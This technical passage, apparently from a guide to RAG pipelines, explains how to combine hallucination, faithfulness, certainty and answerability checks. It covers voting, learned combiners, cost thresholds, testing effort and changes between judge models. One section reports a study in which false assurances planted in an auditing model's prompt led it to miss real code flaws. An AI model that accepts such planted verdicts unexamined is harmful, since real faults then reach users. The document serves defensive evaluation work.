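A detector can also change the generator's text. IBM's hallucination adapter avoids this because the pipeline switches it on only after the base model has finished writing. A detector that raises alarms during generation can't be delayed in this way.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents two detectors of this kind. Both estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. The first is a linear probe on the model's activations, which leaves the model unchanged. The second adds LoRA adapters to the layers that feed the probe. The adapters raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 on long factual answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but they also change the answers, because the same layers produce the text.

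Without restraints, the changes were substantial. The team reports, as an anecdotal observation, that some versions of the detector made the model more cautious, so that it admitted uncertainty where it might otherwise have invented something. This side effect would be welcome, but it would complicate any comparison. If hallucinations became rarer after a developer installed such a detector, the model's added caution might explain the entire drop, rather than the detector's alarms. The AUROC values were also measured on text that the original model wrote, so they may not apply exactly to text from the altered one. A certainty score calibrated on the original model may not apply exactly either.

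Obeso and colleagues limited the problem by adding a penalty to the training:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{detection}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{change}}$$

The second term is the KL divergence between the altered and original models, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ (zero means they are identical). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the divergence was only 0.0046 and the AUROC was still 0.890. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, rated the altered model's answers better 52.8% of the time, so their general quality didn't suffer. But the divergence is an average over many tokens, most of them routine, so it could be low even if the probabilities changed more at the few tokens where the model picks a name or a date.

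### Passing a verdict to the next check

Components can also influence each other through their prompts. A developer might add a line to the faithfulness judge's prompt saying that an earlier check found the passages sufficient, hoping it will help. The judge may then rely on that verdict instead of examining the passages.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this kind of deference in a different field, the search for security flaws in code. They gave language models C and C++ functions along with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false, either reporting a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The study used 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and eleven model configurations, totalling 16,572 audits.

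True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02. False assurances did much more damage than false warnings, which never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven models in a later test. A warning that a safety check is missing prompts the model to search for the check and find it, while an assurance prompts no such search.

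If language models behave the same way in RAG, a false "supported" or "answerable" verdict would do more harm than a false alarm. Code is a favourable setting for catching false notes because the model has the whole function and can test each claim, yet models still accepted many of the assurances. A judge with five long passages might do no better, although the numbers may not carry over.

Suppose the first of two faithfulness checks misses 20% of unfaithful answers, and the second, working independently, catches 75% of those. Both checks then miss 5% of unfaithful answers. If the developer passes the first verdict to the second check, and the second check's catch rate on those answers drops to 60%, both miss 8%. Conflicts become rarer and the dashboard looks better, because the second check now misses more of the same answers as the first.

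Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably solve the problem. The most promising instruction, to treat assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new data. Liu and Gao had more success with a separate model call that checked each note against the code before the main audit and flagged the wrong ones for the auditor. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. In a RAG pipeline, leaving the first verdict out of the second check's prompt and comparing the two verdicts afterwards would be simpler.

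## Turning several verdicts into one decision

When checks conflict, a pipeline still has to decide what to do with the answer. Rating certainty and faithfulness as high or low, and answerability as yes or no, gives eight patterns. For each pattern, the table lists the most likely explanations, a quick test to tell them apart, and a sensible action. It applies to pipelines that have already set aside replies such as "I don't know" and that let the assistant use its own knowledge if it tells the user it is doing so.

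| Certainty | Faithfulness | Answerable? | Likeliest explanations | Cheap test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | A good answer, or an accurate copy of a passage that is wrong | Consult an outside source if the stakes justify it | Show the answer |
| High | High | No | The answerability check erred, or the reply has citations but misses the question | Look for the requested fact in the cited sentence | Show the answer if the fact is there; otherwise retrieve again |
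| High | Low | Yes | The model ignored the passages, or the hallucination detector erred | Score certainty again without the passages | Ask for a new answer that quotes the passages |
| High | Low | No | The model knew the answer, or guessed with too much confidence | Score certainty again without the passages | If it stays high, show the answer with a note that the documents don't contain it; otherwise retrieve again or abstain |
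| Low | High | Yes | The passages contain a fact that is new to the model, or an error | Consult an outside source | Show the answer with its citation, unless the passage is wrong |
| Low | High | No | The retriever missed part of the answer, or the documents cover only part of the question | Retrieve again | Give the supported part and state what is missing |
| Low | Low | Yes | The model misread the passages, or they are on topic but insufficient | Retrieve again with a reworded question | Show a new answer only if it passes the checks |
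| Low | Low | No | The model guessed because the retriever missed the answer or the documents lack it | Retrieve again | Abstain if the second search fails |

How likely each explanation is depends on the product, because it depends on how often each check errs there.

### Three patterns in detail

High certainty, low faithfulness and "answerable" are an odd combination, because together they suggest that the passages contain an answer and the model confidently gave a different one. The same three results can also occur when the model's answer is right and the faithfulness detector is wrong. Suppose a manual gives a pump a 36-month warranty. If the model writes "two years", the usual term for such pumps, it has ignored the manual. If it writes "three years", the answer is right, but a detector that fails to convert months into years may call it unsupported.

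The detector may well be wrong here. Suppose that 10% of answers to answerable questions are unfaithful, and that the detector has the 77% recall and 8% false-alarm rate estimated earlier for IBM's adapter. It would correctly flag 7.7% of all answers to answerable questions and wrongly flag another 7.2%, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

Scoring the answer again without the passages helps separate the two cases. "Two years" should keep most of its certainty, because it came from the model's training. "Three years" should lose most of it, unless the correct term was also in the training data. Asking for a new answer that quotes the manual is a sensible repair in both cases, because a detector can easily match "36 months" to the passage. Danilevsky and colleagues suggest generating several answers and filtering them by faithfulness score. That would help with "two years", but a detector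 that can't convert months to years would keep rejecting "three years".

When certainty is low but faithfulness is high and the question is judged answerable, the passages often contain something the model didn't know. For example, a company's documents may name a chief executive who took office after the model's training ended. A document with the wrong name could produce the same scores, and an outside source can show whether the name is right. A pipeline that withheld every low-certainty answer would lose some of the answers for which retrieval is most useful.

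The third pattern, seen in the Eiffel Tower example, is high certainty, low faithfulness and "unanswerable". The model may know the answer, but certainty is a poor guide when the retriever has found little. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to an answer's wording, to detect unsupported answers. With only one retrieved passage, its AUROC was 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on one dataset and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on another, meaning that unsupported answers usually looked more certain than supported ones. With two passages, both values were about 0.75.

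Retrieving again may therefore find the missing fact and make the certainty score more informative. But the samples were small, with 100 answers per setting, and only 7 of Qwen's answers from one passage were supported. The results for one and two passages came from separate samples. The labels also showed whether an answer was supported, not whether it was true, so some of the confident, unsupported answers may have been correct.

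### Seven rules

Following the table of patterns is the most laborious way to combine verdicts. Simpler rules differ mainly in which errors they let through.

| Rule | Assumes | False alarms | Missed errors | Breaks when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any alarm | Every fault is bad enough to block an answer | Many, and more with each added check | Few | One check is noisy, or looks for a fault that doesn't matter to the product |
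| Block only if all agree | A real fault sets off every check | Few | Many | The checks look for different faults |
| Majority vote | The checks look for the same fault, err independently and are about equally good | Few | Few | Errors are correlated or the checks have different targets |
| Checks in sequence | An early verdict is reliable enough to end the process | Many if any stage can block, few if any stage can approve | The reverse | An early stage is wrong |
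| Weighted average | A high score on one check can make up for a low score on another | Depend on the threshold | Depend on the threshold, but a strong pass can hide an alarm | A score changes its meaning |
| Learned combiner | The labelled examples resemble live traffic | Usually fewer for the same number of missed errors | Usually fewer for the same number of false alarms | Traffic changes, or the labels record the wrong property |
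| Routing by pattern | The thresholds sort exchanges into meaningful groups | Few if the follow-up tests work | Errors that pass every check remain | A pattern is rare, or scores fall close to a threshold |

### Voting

Suppose three checks look for the same fault, each with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed errors |
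|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 20% |
| Block on any alarm | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Block only if all agree | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Majority voting improves on a single check in both columns, but the improvement depends on the checks making errors independently. If the three checks always made the same errors, every rule would have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%.

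Real judges are closer to that extreme than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation $\phi$ of 0.391. For $k$ judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. No voting rule can correct these items, because the votes are unanimous. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three combinations of language models as hallucination detectors. The combinations gave steadier results than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure, which the paper also attributes to correlated errors.

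Voting makes even less sense when the checks test different things. In the Eiffel Tower example, a majority vote would block a true answer because faithfulness and answerability both flag the same missing fact. In the pump example, certainty and answerability would outvote faithfulness and let through the answer "two years", giving the customer the wrong warranty period.

### Checks in sequence

Running the checks one at a time saves money when an early verdict settles the decision. If any check can block an answer, the result is the same as running them all and blocking on any alarm. If any check can approve an answer, the pipeline abstains only when none of them does.

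*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the second arrangement. The model first answers without passages, and the system shows that answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages, generates a new answer, and shows it if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. If neither answer qualifies, the system abstains.

The method comes with a statistical guarantee. If $R$ is the share of shown answers that are wrong, $\alpha$ is the highest share the developer will accept, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, then

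$$P(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

To choose the thresholds, the method tries many pairs on questions with known answers. Suppose one pair shows 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the limit $\alpha$ is 15%. If the true error rate were 15%, the chance of seeing so few errors would be only about 3%. That is low enough to accept a single pair if $\delta$ is 10%. But if the method tried 100 pairs, some bad ones would pass by luck, and the usual correction would require a chance of at most 0.1% for each. BalanceRAG instead starts from one promising pair. Whenever a pair passes, its share of the permitted chance of failure moves to neighbouring pairs, making it easier for them to pass.

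Choosing both thresholds together kept more correct answers than setting each stage separately. On trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B and an 11% error limit, the joint method returned 1,643 correct answers, compared with 1,028 for separate stages and 1,390 for a system that always retrieved. But on the other two datasets, always retrieving did as well or better at every error limit reported for two Llama models. A first stage without retrieval helps little when the model rarely knows the answer.

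The guarantee holds only if live questions resemble the calibration questions. It also depends on the test of correctness, which by default was textual similarity to a reference answer. Like calibration, it applies only on average, so errors can still cluster in one kind of question.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average lets a developer trust some scores more than others. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a "tunable ensemble" that combines $K$ scores, each between 0 and 1:

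$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from component $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The components include agreement among sampled answers, token probabilities and ratings by language models acting as judges. The developer supplies answers already graded as right or wrong, and the software looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. It can choose the threshold afterwards, or choose the weights and threshold together. (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, describe the Python package.)

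Bouchard and Chauhan tested the ensemble on answers from four models to 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. The ensemble had the highest AUROC in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest F1 in 16. The best single score came from agreement among samples in 11 combinations, a judge in 8 and token probabilities in 5. Tuning is useful because a developer can't know beforehand which kind of score will work. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nearly identical answers every time on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so measures of agreement were close to useless there.

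Equal weights are riskier. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak detectors can make a plain average less reliable, and instead uses validation data to learn a weight for each detector.

Even tuned weights can fail if a score's relationship to errors changes. In the experiment by Ansari and Agrahari, perplexity was a good detector of planted errors under ordinary retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. An ensemble tuned on those answers would give perplexity a large weight. With a single passage, that weight could push the combined score in the wrong direction. Retuning wouldn't fully solve this, because the weights can't be negative and tuning could at most reduce a misleading score's weight to zero.

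### Learned combiners

A learned combiner is a small classifier that takes the scores as input. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares the weighted average with logistic regression and two decision-tree methods. The best of the four beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task. Both were picked after the results were known, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do somewhat worse.

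On one set of mathematics problems answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average had an AUROC of 0.80, below the 0.86 for P(True) alone. The tuning could have given P(True) all the weight, but with 19 weights to set, the search evidently missed that solution. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.90. Unlike a weighted average, trees can learn that one score matters only when another is low.

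Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as a default because it was competitive throughout and often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. Combiners transferred fairly well to a second dataset in the same field, where they beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. The study didn't test whether combiners transfer between fields, such as from mathematics to trivia, or between language models.

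Neither study included a score that compares an answer with retrieved passages, so the results don't show how much a faithfulness score would add. The experiments with FRANQ and with the sufficiency verdict, described earlier, are closer to RAG, and their gains over certainty alone were mostly small.

Routing by pattern can work as a simple learned combiner if the developer measures how often answers in each of the eight groups are right. But some groups are rare, which makes their estimates imprecise. If 16 of 20 labelled answers in a group are right, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A regression is a better choice when labels are scarce because it uses all the examples at once.

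### One scale, different events

All the scores in the tunable ensemble run from 0 to 1 and concern the same event, that the answer is correct. Scores for certainty, faithfulness and answerability can also run from 0 to 1, but each concerns a different event.

Averaging certainty and faithfulness scores can hide a difference that a developer would need to know about. An answer with a certainty of 0.95 and a faithfulness of 0.05 has the same average, 0.5, as an answer with a certainty of 0.05 and a faithfulness of 0.95. The first may be a true statement from the model's training, and the second may be an exact copy of a misprint in the passages. The average is also not the probability that either answer is true or that the passages support it.

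A learned combiner avoids this problem because its training labels determine what its output estimates. If the labels record whether answers were true, the combiner estimates truth, and a faithfulness score counts only as far as support predicts truth in that data. It estimates support from the same inputs if the labels record whether answers were supported. If a developer mixes the two kinds of label, the output has no clear meaning.

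Scores may not be probabilities even when they are for the same event. One component of the ensemble rescales the cosine similarity between sampled answers from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. Two answers with a cosine similarity of zero then score 0.5, but this doesn't mean that the answer has a 50% chance of being right.

Averaging can't correct scores that are all too high, because a weighted average always falls between its lowest and highest inputs. Logistic regression can shift the whole scale. GPT-4o answered only 27% of a set of hard factual questions correctly. Both methods separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, but the expected calibration error was 0.32 for the weighted average and 0.05 for logistic regression. On an easier set, where GPT-4o was right 93% of the time, the weighted average had an error of only 0.03, because its high scores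 matched the high accuracy.

### What a wrong answer costs

Calibration matters when a developer sets a threshold based on costs. Suppose that showing a wrong answer costs 5 and withholding a correct one costs 1. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being true, the expected cost of showing it is $5(1-p)$, and the expected cost of refusing is $p$. Showing it is cheaper when

$$5(1-p) < p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

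In general, the threshold for answering is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the sum of the penalties for a wrong answer and a needless refusal. This formula applies a penalty to a refusal only when the answer would have been correct. If every refusal had a penalty of 1, including those that prevented an error, and a wrong answer had a penalty of 5, the threshold would be 80%.

The table applies the costs to three of the values that IBM's certainty component can return. The last column adds the option of sending the question to a person, who always answers correctly at a cost of 0.50.

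| Certainty | Show the answer | Refuse | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the person is unavailable, the pipeline should show answers at 85% certainty and refuse at 75%, although at 85% the choice makes little difference. If the person is available, the pipeline should send them every question with a certainty between 50% and 90%.

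An overconfident score can make the same rule show answers it should withhold. If an answer with a stated confidence of 85% has only a 53% chance of being correct, an error of 0.32, showing it has an expected loss of 2.35, compared with 0.53 for refusing. The pipeline would still show it because 85% is above the threshold.

The threshold that maximises F1 is also unlikely to minimise the total harm from errors, since F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. Bouchard and Chauhan use F1 to tune their thresholds, but note that the right choice in practice depends on how serious the two kinds of error are relative to each other.

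If an assistant may use its own knowledge, the same rule applies even when faithfulness is low. With these costs, the assistant should show the earlier sentence about Africa's highest mountain, which FRANQ's formula gave a 0.915 probability of being true, and withhold the one about Hillary, which it gave 0.33.

### When only the documents count

Some services are allowed to state only what their documents say. An insurer might have this rule for questions about its policies, because customers will treat every sentence as the company's own terms. The main error to avoid is then a statement that the documents don't support, even if it is true.

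Let $q$ be the probability that the documents support the answer. If showing an unsupported statement has a loss of 5 and withholding a supported one has a loss of 1, the calculation is the same as before with $q$ in place of $p$, so the service should show the answer only if $q$ exceeds 5/6. Suppose an answer has a certainty of 95% and a $q$ of 0.05. The expected loss is 4.75 for showing it and 0.05 for withholding it. Raising the certainty to 99.9% changes neither figure, because the calculation doesn't use the probability that the answer is true.

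Certainty is weak evidence of support, as earlier results showed, and when little is retrieved, higher certainty can even indicate less support. Including it in a weighted average would be worse, since a high certainty score could then let through exactly the kind of answer that the rule forbids.

The developer has to check a sample of answers by hand to find out which faithfulness scores correspond to a $q$ above 5/6. The kind of test that BalanceRAG uses can also limit the overall share of unsupported answers. Suppose the developer fixes one threshold in advance, and a reviewer checks 45 randomly chosen answers that passed it. If all 45 are supported, the developer can be 90% confident that at most 5% of the answers that pass are unsupported. If the sample contains one unsupported answer, it has to include 77 answers to give the same confidence.

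Blocking the whole answer is often unnecessary. In the coffee-machine example, the service could delete the sentence about vinegar and keep the other five.

Certainty scores can help the company find mistakes in the source documents. If an answer passes the other two checks but has a low certainty score, someone should check the source for a misprint. Until the company corrects any error, the service can only repeat what is printed or refer the customer to a person.

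## Why testing grows harder with each added check

All the rules in the previous section depend on error rates that a developer has to measure, and each added check increases the number of rates to measure. Danilevsky and colleagues warned about this growing complexity but did not quantify it. The number of possible configurations grows quickly, but a developer can often skip most of them, and labelling enough answers is usually the harder problem.

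### Configurations

Five components that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 configurations. They also form 10 pairs and 10 triples, any of which might interact. A sixth component would raise these numbers to 64, 15 and 20.

Even 32 is too low if a component can run in several ways. IBM's certainty adapter can run before or after generation, with or without the passages. Including "off", that makes five states, so the library has 5 × 2⁴ = 80 configurations. Thresholds multiply the count again, since a cut-off can go in nine places between ten certainty values and nine between ten faithfulness ranges, giving a pipeline with both checks 81 pairs of thresholds. The order of components adds fewer configurations in this library because most have a natural place, but a pipeline that retrieves again after an alarm may run the same check twice on different passages.

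Most of these configurations don't need a separate run. If the pipeline only logs the results of certainty scoring, hallucination detection and citation, none of the three affects the answer, so one run with all three on covers all eight on/off combinations. Only query rewriting and a blocking answerability check change what the other components receive, so the developer has to run only four pipelines, the same four that IBM compared. The developer can also test thresholds afterwards on the stored scores.

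This shortcut stops working once the pipeline acts on its verdicts. If a low faithfulness score triggers a new answer and a low certainty score sends the question to a larger model, the final answer depends on which checks are on and how their thresholds are set. Any of the 32 configurations might then behave differently from the rest.

### Outputs

IBM's certainty adapter can return ten values, and its answerability adapter can return two. The hallucination adapter has twelve possible outputs for each sentence of an answer: ten ranges, "unanswerable" and "NA". A one-sentence answer therefore has 10 × 12 × 2 = 240 possible combinations. Each further sentence multiplies the total by 12, so an answer of $n$ sentences has $20 \times 12^n$ combinations.

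| Sentences | Combinations | Ignoring the order of the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 2,880 | 1,560 |
| 3 | 34,560 | 7,280 |
| 6 | about 59.7 million | 247,520 |

Nobody can test 60 million combinations, and most would never occur. Thresholds reduce them to the eight patterns in the previous section, or to twelve if "unanswerable" and "NA" get a category of their own, but some detail is lost. Under IBM's rule, an answer with one unsupported sentence out of six falls into the same pattern as one with all six unsupported.

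### Labels

To find out how often the answers in a pattern are wrong, someone has to check a sample of them. For an error rate $p$ and a margin of error $E$, the sample size at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Estimating an error rate to within 5 percentage points takes the most labelled answers, 385, when the rate is 50%. If the rate is around 10%, 139 are enough, although 5 points either way is then a wide margin.

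Some patterns are rare. If a pattern makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample needs about 38,500 exchanges to include 385 examples of it. Labeling 385 exchanges at three minutes each takes about 19 hours, while labeling all 38,500 takes 1,925 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

The pipeline records its verdicts automatically, so the developer can pick out the 385 exchanges with the rare pattern and label only those. But collecting the 38,500 exchanges needed to find them takes 77 days at 500 questions a day. The same precision for all eight patterns requires 3,080 labels, or 154 hours of labeling, and the results apply to only one configuration.

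### Interactions

Detecting an interaction effect takes more data than detecting the effect of a single check. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose a developer scores $N$ answers, half from pipelines with a check and half from pipelines without it. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimated effect of the check has a standard error of

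$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

An interaction with another component compares four groups of $N/4$ answers, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The error for an interaction is twice as large as for a main effect, and halving it takes four times as many answers, so an interaction of the same size as a main effect needs four times the sample. The 16 in the title is for an interaction half as large, which multiplies the sample by four again. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same growth, with the required sample rising from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction is halved and then halved again.

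The factor of four applies when the main effect is averaged over pipelines with and without the other component. If the developer measures the check's effect only with the other component off, that estimate uses half the data, and an interaction of the same size needs only twice the sample.

A small study can also overestimate the interactions it detects. If it has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large. A team that tests ten pairs of components and reports only the significant interactions will probably exaggerate their size.

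With the standard deviation of 0.43 and correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gain takes about 300 questions. The same chance of detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 3,200, almost four times as many as the benchmark in IBM's experiment contains.

### Replacing a component

A finished test doesn't stay valid for long. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls this problem the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When one input to a learned model changes, the best weights for the other inputs may change too. A learned combiner of verdicts has this weakness because the weight it gives to certainty depends on how good the hallucination detector was when the developer fitted the combiner.

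Even improving a component can make the pipeline worse. Suppose a developer wants to show only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right. The certainty component is overconfident and gives such answers a score of 85% or more, so the developer sets the threshold at 85%. A better-calibrated replacement gives many of the same answers a score of 75%, and the pipeline starts to withhold them because the threshold was fitted to the old scores.

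Sculley and colleagues add that improving one component can make the combined system less accurate if that component's remaining errors are more strongly correlated with those of the other components.

Developers who rely on hosted models can't avoid replacing them. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. The paper adds that a single question in a business application may pass through a safety check, intent classification, query rewriting, generation and formatting, and that all of these steps need new tests when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers may also update a model without changing its address, and that they rarely disclose in their release notes what got worse.

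Average scores can hide these losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times on each of 900 benchmark questions and tasks. They counted a change on an item as reliable if it was statistically significant and the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. On an instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. It did reliably better on 11.3% of the items and reliably worse on 8.3%. They chose benchmarks on which the models often gave mixed results, so these percentages would presumably be lower on easier tasks.

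The 50 repetitions matter because a model may get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which a single run per item missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged items. Repetition requires many more responses, though, and their own comparison of three models took 135,000.

Some of the losses were in format rather than content. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the output might not notice these differences, but they would affect software that expects a verdict in an exact format.

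### New judges

The same thing happens when the replaced model is itself a check. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 got right, Qwen 3.0 got 22.6% wrong. This share also depended on the prompt. For a move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

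In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three models that scored machine-learning research proposals and changed nothing else. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, although newer judges are commonly expected to be stricter. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a pipeline had selected the top 30%, 59% of the selection would have changed.

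The Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed only when turning its assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The failure didn't appear when the same model judged code, so a test on code would not have revealed the problem with proposals.

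Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples, with about 200 calls, before using it. The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift up or down | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Recalibrate |
| The order of the items changes | Gemma 3 to 4 | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Most scores bunch at one value | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new judge |

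Recalibration takes little effort but removes only part of the disagreement between judges. When the team moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two judges put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the threshold. Recalibrating on the fixed examples reduced this to 19%. The procedure has also had little independent testing, since the team set its cut-offs after seeing some of the data and then tried them on only two more pairs of models.

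### Thresholds fail before rankings do

A detector can still rank answers well when the generator changes. Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on text from five models and tested each on the other models' text, where they still worked well. All did better on text from smaller models, perhaps because a larger model's text contains true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned. But methods based on token probabilities may need more work when the generator changes. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) train a separate detector for each language model.

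A detector's threshold seems to carry over to new data less well than its AUROC. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs an answer through a second model and uses that model's activations, so it needs no access to the generator. On a different dataset, its AUROC was still between 0.837 and 0.943, but its default threshold fitted even less well than on the original data. *Grounding Probes* concludes that developers have to set a new threshold if their system's hallucination rate differs from RAGTruth's.

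*HalluScan* (2026) shows how badly an old threshold can fail. Models hallucinated in 93% of answers to its science questions but only 2.5% of answers to its common-sense questions. Thresholds tuned on data where hallucinations were common had an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, barely better than the 0.05 from flagging every answer. Upgrading to a generator that hallucinates less could cause a similar, though probably milder, mismatch.

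### What modularity secures

IBM's Granite Libraries address part of this problem with separately trained adapters. IBM Research compares a language model to a program built as a single block, where changing one behaviour means retraining the whole model or writing very detailed prompts. It likens adapters to software modules, which a team can test against a specification and add or replace individually. Specialisation also improves accuracy. On a test of whether responses meet stated requirements, Granite 4.1 3B had a balanced accuracy of 51% when prompted and 84% with the adapter for that task.

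The argument is sound for the adapters themselves. Because the base model's weights stay fixed and each adapter runs separately, a new hallucination adapter can't change the certainty score of a given answer. Tests of the certainty adapter therefore remain valid, which wouldn't be true if a developer retrained one model to do both jobs. How much a replacement leaves intact depends on the part:

| Replaced part | Results that still hold | Tests to repeat |
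|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detector | Error rates of the other checks | The new detector, its threshold, any combiner and the conflict rates |
| Query rewriter | Each check's output for a given input | Error rates on the newly retrieved passages, and the conflict rates |
| Generator, with the checks on another model | Answerability results, at least for single-turn questions | Certainty calibration, faithfulness errors and thresholds, and the conflict rates |
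| Base model shared by all the checks | None for the checks | Everything |

Conflict rates appear in the first three rows because they also depend on how often the checks' errors coincide. With the false-alarm rates estimated earlier for IBM's adapters, the checks could conflict in about 10% to 26% of good exchanges even if both adapters met their specifications exactly. IBM Research accepts that modularity "won't solve every challenge" but doesn't discuss this problem.

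### Comparing pipelines

Danilevsky and colleagues recommend building comparison pipelines without some components, and using measures that reflect what each component contributes. The version that takes the least work removes one component at a time. With five components, this takes six pipelines, including the full one, rather than the 32 needed to test every combination.

Removing one component at a time can underestimate components that do overlapping work. In IBM's results, removing either rewriting or the answerability check from the full pipeline lowered the joint score by 4 points, which suggests that removing both would lower it by 8. Removing both lowered it by 11. With more overlap, each component could look useless because the other makes up for its removal, and a developer who then removed both would lower the score considerably.

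Comparisons have the advantage of depending less on which judge marks the answers. In Chong's test of 16 pipelines, the two alternative judges gave average scores 0.53 and 0.85 points lower than the original judge's, but the two most useful features still had significant effects. A fixed pass mark of 4 would have given very different results depending on the judge.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of features, also uses its data efficiently. In Chong's experiment, each feature's effect is estimated from about 380 answers with the feature and 380 without. Testing one feature at a time against the plain pipeline, with the same 48 answers per pipeline, would have compared only 48 with 48. However, each added feature doubles the number of runs. Four features required 768 planned runs, and a fifth would have raised that to 1,536.

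A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. For five components, a developer could test the 16 configurations with zero, two or four components on. These are enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten pair interactions if interactions among three or more components are negligible. If they aren't, the estimate for each pair includes the interaction among the other three components, and the data can't separate the two.

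Halving the number of configurations saves set-up work, but it doesn't reduce the labelling needed for the same precision. The standard error of an interaction depends on the total number of labelled answers, however many configurations they come from.

### Pairwise testing

Software testers have a more economical method for finding faults. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors occurs at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two factors that have three values each and two factors that have two. Testing every combination would take 36 tests, but nine cover all the pairs. For five components that are on or off, six configurations are enough:

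| Configuration | Rewriting | Answerability | Certainty | Hallucination detection | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | On | On | On |

For any two columns, the table contains all four combinations of on and off. None of its configurations has all five components on, so a developer who plans to use all five should add that configuration as a seventh.

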